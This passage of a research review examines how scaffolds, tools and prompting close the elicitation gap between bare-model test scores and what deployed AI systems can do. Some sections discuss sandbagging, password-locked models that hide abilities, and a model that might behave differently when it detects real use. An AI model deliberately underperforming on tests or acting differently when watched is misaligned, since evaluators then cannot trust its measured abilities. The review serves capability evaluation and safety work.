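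Workers' estimates of what AI can do are higher than recorded use. Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and the answers fell between the observed figures and the 2023 predictions. These were regular users, and 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, the typical worker thought ChatGPT could halve the time needed for about 37% of tasks in their occupation, but workers were unsure about roughly half of these judgements.

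### Where the E2 tasks went

Ordinary chat products can now do some of what the raters in 2023 imagined would need added software. The rubric's examples of E2 software included summarising documents of more than 2,000 words and looking up recent facts on the internet, and neither now needs a specialised program. Anthropic notes that early chat products had no web search or tools, whereas its models can now work for hours inside its products for coding and office work. The 2023 ratings do not separate these two kinds of change. Handling longer documents is mostly an improvement in the model, while web search is complementary software that the model's own developer supplies.

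The 2026 rubric defines the system "alone" as an agent that can browse the web and use standard office programs. The newer raters put only 12% to 24% of tasks in E2, down from 41%. Their average score implies that E1 grew from 13.5% to between 19% and 25%, so on balance only about a third of the fall in E2 went into E1. The rest went into E0, meaning the newer raters did not expect even added software to halve the time. In one version of the new index, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

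These shares are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The same seven models gave an average score of 0.31 with the articles and other background and 0.47 without them, compared with an average of 0.35 in 2023. Whether estimated exposure has risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on whether the models were given that background. They were also fairly small models rating what much larger ones can do, which may have made their scores too cautious.

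*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) takes a more direct approach by counting the software. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other programs. Over those 16 months, tools that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, grew from 27% of use to 65%. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads, so developers have built most of this software for themselves. Public collections leave out what companies build in-house, so the real spread across industries is probably wider.

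### Does the first premise hold?

The premise is that language models are a general-purpose technology whose effects come largely through complementary software. Eloundou and colleagues judged them against the three usual criteria for such a technology. They relied on earlier research as evidence of continuing improvement, and progress since 2023 has strengthened that part of the case. Their evidence of wide use was their own ratings, which put 80% of US workers in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks are exposed. Only 34 occupations, such as roof bolters and dishwashers, had no exposed tasks on any measure.

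The third property, spurring innovation among users, had the weakest support in 2023 because it rested on E2, which depended on software that raters had only imagined. Stein's count now provides some of the missing evidence, mainly for one industry. The original study rated a single generation of models, so it still leaves open whether added software is worth more with a better model, as innovational complementarity requires. Recorded use so far fits the forecast of Daniel Rock, who co-wrote the study and told Knowledge at Wharton that where models need extra software, retraining and changes in management, "the labor market impact will take a while".

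The ratings measure time saved on paid work, not harm or newly possible tasks, but the first premise concerns only economic effects. There is good evidence that language models are a general-purpose technology in their economic effects.

The "largely" in the first premise is harder to establish. In the 2023 ratings, about 70% of the exposed tasks needed added software. In the 2026 ratings, the share is between a third and just over a half, but these ratings count an agent with a browser and office programs as the model alone. A bare model has neither, so the share that depends on software of some kind must be higher, though nobody has estimated by how much. The first premise is therefore plausible as worded, and fairly well supported if "largely" is changed to "in large part".

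## The elicitation gap and how it is measured

The exposure ratings were forecasts, mostly about software that nobody had built. Where the software exists, a researcher can test the same model with less help and with more, then compare the scores. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured score and what the same model achieves with better elicitation. The larger this gap usually is, the more tests of bare models understate what deployed systems can do.

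### Why a low score proves so little

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not.

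A test can show that a model has an ability, but to show that the model lacks it, the tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can try them all. Bengio and colleagues write that performance on dangerous tasks depends so heavily on the prompt and the choice of examples that it is hard to prove with confidence that a system cannot do something. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this to AI companies' own tests, which measure what each company's prompts, scaffold and training budget brought out. An outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power may get more from the same model.

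The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. METR (2024), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists several ways a score can be too high. For example, the model may have memorised a solution during training, or a scoring bug may give credit for a wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues say that most developers neither track nor disclose whether their models have trained on the test questions.

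Even when every success is genuine, the lower bound shows only the direction of the error. A score of 30% could mean a true figure of 31% or 90%. We need measurements of the gap to conclude that bare-model tests understate anything by enough to matter.

### Inability, poor elicitation and sandbagging

A model can score badly because it lacks the ability, because the test failed to draw the ability out, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats sandbagging as one of the abilities a model would need to evade human control. A better scaffold won't necessarily stop a model from sandbagging, and no scaffold helps if the ability is missing. The argument about complementary software concerns the second cause, poor elicitation.

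In its guidelines, METR tries to separate inability from poor elicitation by examining failed runs. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For instance, the agent's code may have cut off part of the instructions, or the model may have submitted an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. METR also has a category for "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task might hurt performance on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget before it finishes, but telling it to check less could make it fail other tasks.

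The boundary between these categories is unclear. METR's "real" failures include some that a much better scaffold would fix if someone did the work to build it. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether failures fall into these categories. In practice, a finding that a model can't do a task often means that nobody got it to do the task with a given amount of effort.

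A calculator, like the French-English dictionary, supplies an ability instead of drawing one out. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a model that gets its sums right only with a calculator lacks the ability to do arithmetic. That matters little for estimating deployed risk, because an attacker can use a calculator too. The elicitation gap, as researchers usually measure it, includes both gains from drawing out an ability and gains from supplying one.

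Greenblatt and colleagues also tested how well further training can recover a model's hidden abilities. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the demonstrations were often wrong, the models did worse regardless of how many demonstrations were used. The results are encouraging for testers who can retrain a model and have good examples, but Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the results don't help estimate what tools or a scaffold would add.

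### Standing in for the adversary

A company deciding whether to release a model needs some assurance that its users will not get more out of the model than the company did. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines elicitation by this purpose, as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform in deployment. The paper divides elicitation into two kinds that use similar techniques.

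*Human-bounding elicitation* covers what a human adversary could get from a model by prompting it, retraining it or building a scaffold. The company hires a red team to play the adversary. If the team is at least as capable as the real adversaries, its best result can serve as a ceiling on what they could get. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try the same thing. If someone publishes a better scaffold, both groups can use it.

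*Generalization-bounding elicitation* covers behaviour by the model itself that inputs in deployment might bring out but the test did not. For example, a model might sandbag during the test, then stop when it picks up subtle cues that it is in real use. The company has to construct and test a model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could, because a red team of people trying to misuse the model would not settle this question.

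Complementary software mostly raises the human problem, since people build the tools. The red team's result is strictly a lower bound on what the model can do, and it can serve as a ceiling only if no adversary will do better. Redwood Research's comparison with terrorists assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep improving the software around it. Redwood Research doubts that a company can find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can at least repeat the test as scaffolds improve.

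### Compute-equivalent gain

Measuring the gap raises a problem of units. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may be very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as a common unit. They studied *post-training enhancements*, techniques that improve a model after its main training run at small cost compared with that run, and sorted them into five types:

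- Tools: teaching the model to use something new, such as a web browser.
- Prompting: changing the text the model receives, for example by adding solved examples.
- Scaffolding: programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution choice: generating several answers and picking one.
- Data: producing more or better material for further training.

The *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from an enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

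1. Measure the score, *p*, of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score, *p*\*, of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute, *C*′, that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points on a test, and a new prompting method raises a model's score from 40% to 54%. Matching that 14-point improvement through training would take 10<sup>14/20</sup> times as much compute, so the gain is about 5. On a test where tenfold compute adds only 5 points, the same improvement gives a gain of 10<sup>14/5</sup>, or about 630. The gain is higher because extra training helps much less on the second test, while the prompting method is equally useful on both. Davidson and colleagues warn that a very high gain may reflect such low returns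 to training.

They took their numbers from other researchers' papers and ran no experiments of their own. Usually they looked for a small model with an enhancement that beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's then gave a minimum for the gain from the enhancement.

### A small model with a calculator

One of their cases comes from *Toolformer* (2023). Its developers took GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and trained it further on text into which they had inserted calls to five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a question-answering system and a translator. The resulting model could call tools without being told when to. The developers compared it with the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times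 as much compute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Filling in missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

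Toolformer beat GPT-3 on arithmetic, dates and filling in missing facts, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on those tasks at more than 20. Its calendar helped with dates as the watch did in Eloundou and colleagues' example. Toolformer lost to GPT-3 on trivia, partly because its search engine was crude and it could not reword failed searches. It still beat OPT, which was trained with about seven times as much compute as Toolformer, so the gain on trivia was more than 7. The translator brought no consistent advantage over plain GPT-J. The gain from one set of tools therefore ranged from 1 (no improvement) to more than 20, depending on the task.

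The tools don't explain all of Toolformer's lead over GPT-3 on the arithmetic problems. With its tools switched off, Toolformer still did slightly better, possibly because its extra training included many worked sums. The two models also came from different families with different training data.

The same work includes a small test of innovational complementarity. The developers gave three of the tools to four smaller models, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The tools made little difference to the smallest models, except for Wikipedia search, and the benefit appeared only at around 775 million parameters. The same software therefore helped a better model more, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory assumes. Davidson and colleagues saw this pattern with other enhancements too. But all these models were tiny by today's standards, and the pattern may not continue once a model can do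 the tasks unaided.

### What the 2023 estimates showed

The table gives one of Davidson and colleagues' estimates for each type. The one-time cost is a share of the original training compute.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting: asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
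| Scaffolding: LATS, an agent that explores many possible actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data: further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder ones | about 10% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the gains they could estimate were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Further training usually used less than 1% of the original compute. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000. Many organisations that could never train such a model could therefore afford to improve one. The AI Security Institute still says that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times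 the training compute.

That range deserves less weight than it gets. Researchers who invent a technique tend to report the tests on which it shines, and these were the only results available to Davidson and colleagues. Some of the comparisons were also unfair to the larger model. Google had undertrained the biggest version of its PaLM model for its size, which inflated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning, and data from newer models gave much lower figures. One method of estimation put the gain from cleaned papers combined with majority voting at 1.2 million on a mathematics test, which nobody should believe. (In majority voting, the model answers many times and submits its most common answer.)

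Benchmarks were often narrow as well. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 when people rated how well it followed them, but no gain on many standard language tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that the gain from some improvements depends on how much compute went into the model. A multiplier measured on a small model may therefore not apply to a large one.

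The measure works least well for scaffolding, the type of enhancement that matters most to the argument about bare models. A bare model cannot browse the web or run a chemistry robot however long its developer trains it, so there is no *C*′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues therefore left several agents out of the calculation, and their estimates omit some of the largest changes in what a system can do.

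Researchers also don't know how enhancements combine. Multiplying the figures for step-by-step reasoning and for picking the best of 100 answers would give a combined figure of more than 230. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the true combined figure is usually much lower, but few studies had measured enhancements both separately and together. AlphaCode, a coding system, is a partial exception. Its developers added six techniques one after another, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the additions coincided with slight drops.

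These figures are dated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the enhancements in the survey date from 2022 and 2023, and developers have since built some of them into the model. For example, users once had to ask for step-by-step reasoning, but companies now train models to do it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated in 2025 that this training, together with longer thinking, improved performance on mathematics and science tests as much as roughly ten times the compute would, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Tests of bare models today therefore already include part of what Davidson and colleagues counted as an enhancement.

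### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that avoided some of these problems by holding the underlying model fixed. METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing servers, building simple web services and answering hard science questions with a browser. Each agent could process up to 500,000 tokens per task, a limit METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed.

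METR built four scaffolds. The simplest gave the model a short prompt and let it run commands and Python code. The most elaborate added tools for editing files, browsing and handling images. At every step, the model also proposed eight actions, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Simplest | 5% (± 2) |
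| June 2023 release | Simplest | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 release | Most elaborate | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's post-training, the training that turned the pretrained model into a product, raised the success rate sixfold. METR's best agent improved about as much when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's work on the scaffold then added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two scores are treated as independent, the margins of error allow for a gain of anywhere from zero to about 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once a company has trained the model well for agent tasks, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

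A different scaffold could easily lower a model's performance. METR also tried AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, two openly available scaffolds, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

In METR's results, post-training made about as much difference as a new generation of model, and the better scaffold made much less. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites METR as having shown that elicitation matters much more than the model version, but the results don't support this.

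The large first step may be exaggerated. METR spent only a day or two getting the pretrained model to act as an agent, and more effort would probably have raised the 5%. It also chose some task families because a similar agent had managed at least one of their tasks, which could make the differences between agents look larger. The second step may be understated, because METR could retrain GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, without access to the weights, and left many obvious techniques untried.

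Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the tests' total weight and cybersecurity only 2%, so these were not mainly tests of dangerous abilities. METR thought OpenAI might have done less to optimise GPT-4 for dangerous tasks, which would leave outsiders more room to improve its performance on them.

METR's experiment does not include a bare model in the narrow sense. Even its simplest scaffold was an agent loop with a command line, and the public could not use the pretrained GPT-4. Most of Davidson and colleagues' estimates also start from pretrained models, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. The bug-fixing experiments by Yang and colleagues come closer to the comparison needed here, since they tested a released model with and without a loop.

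For models of that period, testing a pretrained model, or a released one without a loop, could miss most of what an agent would achieve. Testing a released model in a competent loop missed much less on METR's tasks, though a better interface still helped noticeably with the bugs.

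## How much scaffolds add to recent models

In 2026 researchers published about a dozen controlled comparisons of scaffolds, and their main results appear to conflict. Starace measured gaps of up to 28 points between scaffolds for a single model. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether agents solved a task. Much of the conflict comes from different baselines. A few studies compare a scaffold with a bare model, most compare it with a minimal loop, and some compare one finished product with another. The studies also differ in the kind of task, how much computation they allow, and whether the developer had trained the model to work in that scaffold.

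### From a bare model to a minimal loop

Most of the new studies don't compare their agents with a bare model, because their tasks require running commands and a bare model would score close to zero. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does make the comparison, using tasks where everything the model needs fits in the prompt. In one task, the model gets 700 short memos and has to name exactly the 15 that conflict with the rest. In another, it has to find the five people out of 160 who meet several conditions, using evidence scattered over many documents. The bare models could reason before they answered, so they lacked only tools and further turns.

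Pham and colleagues then ran the same five models in four scaffolds. OpenCode is an open-source coding product. RLM splits the prompt into pieces and sends them to further runs of the model. This version of ReAct can search and read documents but has no command line. The table gives the average percentage of fully correct answers on the four tasks.

| Model | Bare model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | RLM | ReAct |
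|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 68 | 40.5 | 53.5 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 25 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5 | 42.5 | 38 | 27 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 33 | 38.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold, four of the five models gained 8 to 33 points. The memo task shows where the gain can come from. When GPT-5.6 Sol read all the memos in one pass, it named the right 15 in 44% of cases. With a command line, it collected the facts in a table, wrote a short program to compare them, and got every case right at half the cost. A scaffold can also make a strong model do worse than it does with no tools. In OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol often reread the memos instead of writing a program, and its score fell to 10%. On a task of matching equivalent programs, its score fell from 44% with no tools to zero in OpenCode.

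The gain can be larger when the loop also brings in information. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, asked an open model 199 questions about scientific papers. It answered 38.7% correctly from memory and 87.4% in a system with 45 tools for searching, reading and calculating. A simpler system, which ran one search and pasted the results into the prompt, made every model they tried do worse than it did alone. The 49-point gain reflects more than the effect of a minimal loop, and a model can't be expected to recall every figure in a specialist's library.

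Sometimes the scaffold contains part of the solution. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), an automatic system wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 48.8% on its own across four reasoning tests. The scaffolds added 27.5 points on average, and with the best one, the small model beat the full GPT-5.4, run without a scaffold, on all four tests. The small model scored nearly perfectly on the test where the scaffold could turn the reasoning into fixed code. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, such code gives the model an ability it did not have. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why even a plain loop can add an ability. A model that can carry out each step of a procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure in a single call.

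Adding a first, basic scaffold to a recent model often raises its score by tens of points. The gain was only 8 points for the strongest model in the one direct comparison with a minimal loop, where the prompt contained everything the model needed. On tasks that require changing something on a computer, models have almost no success without a scaffold and some success with one. The 2026 studies of bug repair did not measure the gain over a bare model, so the clearest figure for bug repair is still the rise from 2.67% to 11% that Yang and colleagues reported in 2024.

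### From a minimal loop to a coding product

AI companies put far more work into their coding products than evaluators put into test scaffolds. In February 2026 METR tested whether the products therefore do much better on its main measure, the *time horizon*. To calculate it, METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, and more often on shorter ones, though the agent itself may finish in minutes.

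METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and reads the result. It ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and in Triframe, a scaffold in which several copies of the model propose actions at each step and others choose the best. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

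Companies design both products for a person who checks in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering further help, although there was no user. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A tight token budget was probably not the reason, because quadrupling the budget barely changed Opus 4.5's horizon. The test did not include the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI made for Codex. The researcher doubted that this version would more than double the horizon, but even a doubling would be large, and the results are too noisy to rule out a moderate gain.

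*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives a tighter estimate for bug repair. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs with nothing changed, which most studies don't do. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. On 445 other tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

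Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the experiment, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. A release of Claude Code from a year earlier came within one task of the current release when both ran Claude Opus 5. But a difference of a few tasks out of 45 means little. Liu and Han calculate that a real gap of 13 points would show up as statistically significant only about half the time.

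They did find larger effects in some pairings of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when its reply hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

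Dan and colleagues got similar results with three open models in three scaffolds on 642 harder bug-fixing and feature-writing tasks. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs. All nine combinations solved at least 84% of the tasks, so a better scaffold had little room to help.

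A scaffold can also make a sizeable difference to a model's success rate while explaining little of the variation in its results. The third model, Inkling, solved 91.6% of the tasks in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi, a lean open-source scaffold. That 7.5-point gap accounts for only about 1.3% of the variation in its results across the two scaffolds, because whether it solves a given task depends on many other things. Starace's 28 points therefore can't be compared directly with Dan and colleagues' 0.3%, which is a share of variation, and the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

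Products add more when the work is less routine. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ProgramBench, in which the agent gets a working program without its source code and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 51.7% with OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1% with mini-SWE-agent and 52.5% with OpenCode. Both models did slightly better with Claude Code than with OpenCode.

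Hu and colleagues also added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files added about 4 points. Subagents with roles designed for this kind of task, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 4 to 6 points. Compressing the conversation history lowered the score by 4 to 5 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later. All the parts together recovered most of the products' advantage. When the task was to copy jq, a program for processing data files, the model in mini-SWE-agent queried the original 133 times and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With all the parts added, it made 43 queries and its copy passed 68%.

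The setup may have favoured the larger scaffolds. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and cut the step limit from 1,000 to 300. A model usually runs one command per step in mini-SWE-agent but often makes several calls per step in OpenCode, so a step limit constrains mini-SWE-agent more.

On bug repair, a product typically scores 0 to 5 points higher than a sound minimal loop using the same model. On writing whole programs, the gain was 7 to 9 points for two strong open models, but it might have been smaller if the models had been free to reason at length.

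### Why some gaps are much larger

Starace's 28-point gap comes from GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Of the three scaffolds, one was a ReAct loop, one had the model play a planner, an actor and a rater, and one had it write a full plan before acting. Each model had three attempts at 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones. The table gives the gap between the best and worst scaffold in percentage points, excluding runs spoiled by provider-side errors.

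| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The design of the loop probably doesn't explain all of Opus 4.7's 28-point gap. The ReAct loop, where the model did worst on the harder questions, had a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The two more structured designs had the same tools as each other, and across both levels they helped Opus by nearly the same amount. The difference in tools could therefore explain much of the gap. The errors also mostly affected Opus's runs in the two structured designs, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. That understates how well the two designs performed, but leaving the runs out may overstate it if the errors fell mainly on difficult questions.

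Starace had also planned to let the models reason at length but switched this off to save money. A scaffold that makes the model plan and check its work may partly substitute for reasoning. Liu and Han found limited evidence for this. When they switched off reasoning for one Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the two products. With only 45 tasks, this could partly be noise, but it suggests that experiments without reasoning overstate how much elaborate scaffolds add to models that people normally run with reasoning on.

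A second large gap is harder to explain away. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with reasoning set to high and up to eight hours per task. It used four scaffolds that accept any model, plus each company's own product. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Own company's product |
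|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 | 56 |

Pi was the worst scaffold for Claude and the best for GPT. GPT-6 Astra solved twice as many of these tasks as Claude in Pi, but Claude solved more in OpenHands. There was only one run per task, so the smaller differences may be chance. Claude's drop from 36 tasks to 19 is probably too large to be chance, unless reruns vary much more here than they did on bug repair.

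Li and colleagues read the records of matched runs to see what went wrong in different scaffolds. The models usually noticed and repaired errors when the scaffold reported them. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, and in 34 runs across two sets of tasks, a command hung and the agent waited until its time ran out, though GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run after the same action fails repeatedly, which ended 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept leaving out a required part of an editing command.

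A simple default scaffold can lower a model's performance by more than all the extra engineering in a product raises it elsewhere. For an evaluator, avoiding a bad match between model and scaffold seems more important than using the most sophisticated scaffold.

### When the scaffold seems to matter more than the model

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models in several scaffolds. The price of a run and the set of tasks together explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding which scaffold was used as a predictor improved the prediction more than adding which model was used.

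This result concerns value for money and does not show that scaffolds affect ability more than models do. Better models tend to cost more, so an equation that includes price probably accounts for part of the difference between them. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one set of tasks, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the tasks. Gundlach and colleagues also measured the scaffolds against the leaderboard's own general-purpose scaffold, and they note that many would look "comparatively amazing" against a baseline with no tools.

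*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved success rates by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. But it compared frontier models of similar strength. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the model explained nine times as much of the variation in results as the scaffold. The relative effect depends on how much the models and scaffolds in a study differ, so no single ratio applies to all studies.

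Scaffolds often differ much more in cost than in accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the strongest cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to one built for the task gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Liu and Han found cost differences from under 10% to a factor of four. Paying more did not reliably improve results. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks.

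A cheaper scaffold can raise the success rate of a user who has a fixed budget and can tell when an attempt has worked. Suppose each attempt at a task has an independent 5% chance of success, and the user can afford only one. With a scaffold that is 40 times cheaper, the user can afford 40 attempts and has an 87% chance of at least one success. In practice the gain would be smaller, because repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. Comparisons that give each scaffold one attempt per task miss this advantage.

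### Training a model and its scaffold together

So far the model has stayed fixed while the scaffold changed, but developers also train models inside scaffolds. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behavior led to success. If all the attempts take place in one scaffold, the model may also learn habits that work only there. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that rely on the scaffold's signals for when to reflect or stop, and fail to plan for themselves in a scaffold without them.

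In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in a scaffold called ZeroClaw raised its success rate there by 13.5 points. The same training raised its success rate by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, only a quarter to a third as much. Liu and Han cite experiments in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. Li and colleagues describe a method that trained a Qwen model in various scaffolds. It added 0.6 points in Qwen's own coding product and 22.6 in Codex, presumably because the model already suited Qwen's product. Testing a model in an unfamiliar scaffold may therefore miss a good deal of capability that a modest amount of further training would bring out.

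Developers have an incentive to prevent this because customers use many scaffolds. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in the same scaffold that customers receive, after earlier training on examples from several others. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training in many small scaffolds built from one minimal loop, so that the model learns to solve the task in whatever scaffold it is given. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained across a range of simple scaffolds did better in Claude Code, which they had never used, than models trained only in OpenClaw.

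Leading models seem to get only a small advantage from their own company's scaffold. Claude and Claude Code did exceptionally well together on one set of tasks, which led Gundlach and colleagues to speculate that Anthropic improves the two together. But in Liu and Han's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 was only about 2 points better in Claude Code on the larger set of bugs and no better on the hard ones. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of three sets of tasks, while Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra.

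*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) goes further by changing the scaffold during training. While a model with 9 billion parameters practised fixing bugs, a second model rewrote its tools and a third wrote advice on its mistakes. This raised scores on three bug-repair tests by 6 to 13 points compared with training the model alone. The gains from the advice remained after the researchers removed it, so the model had absorbed that part of the scaffold.

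### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

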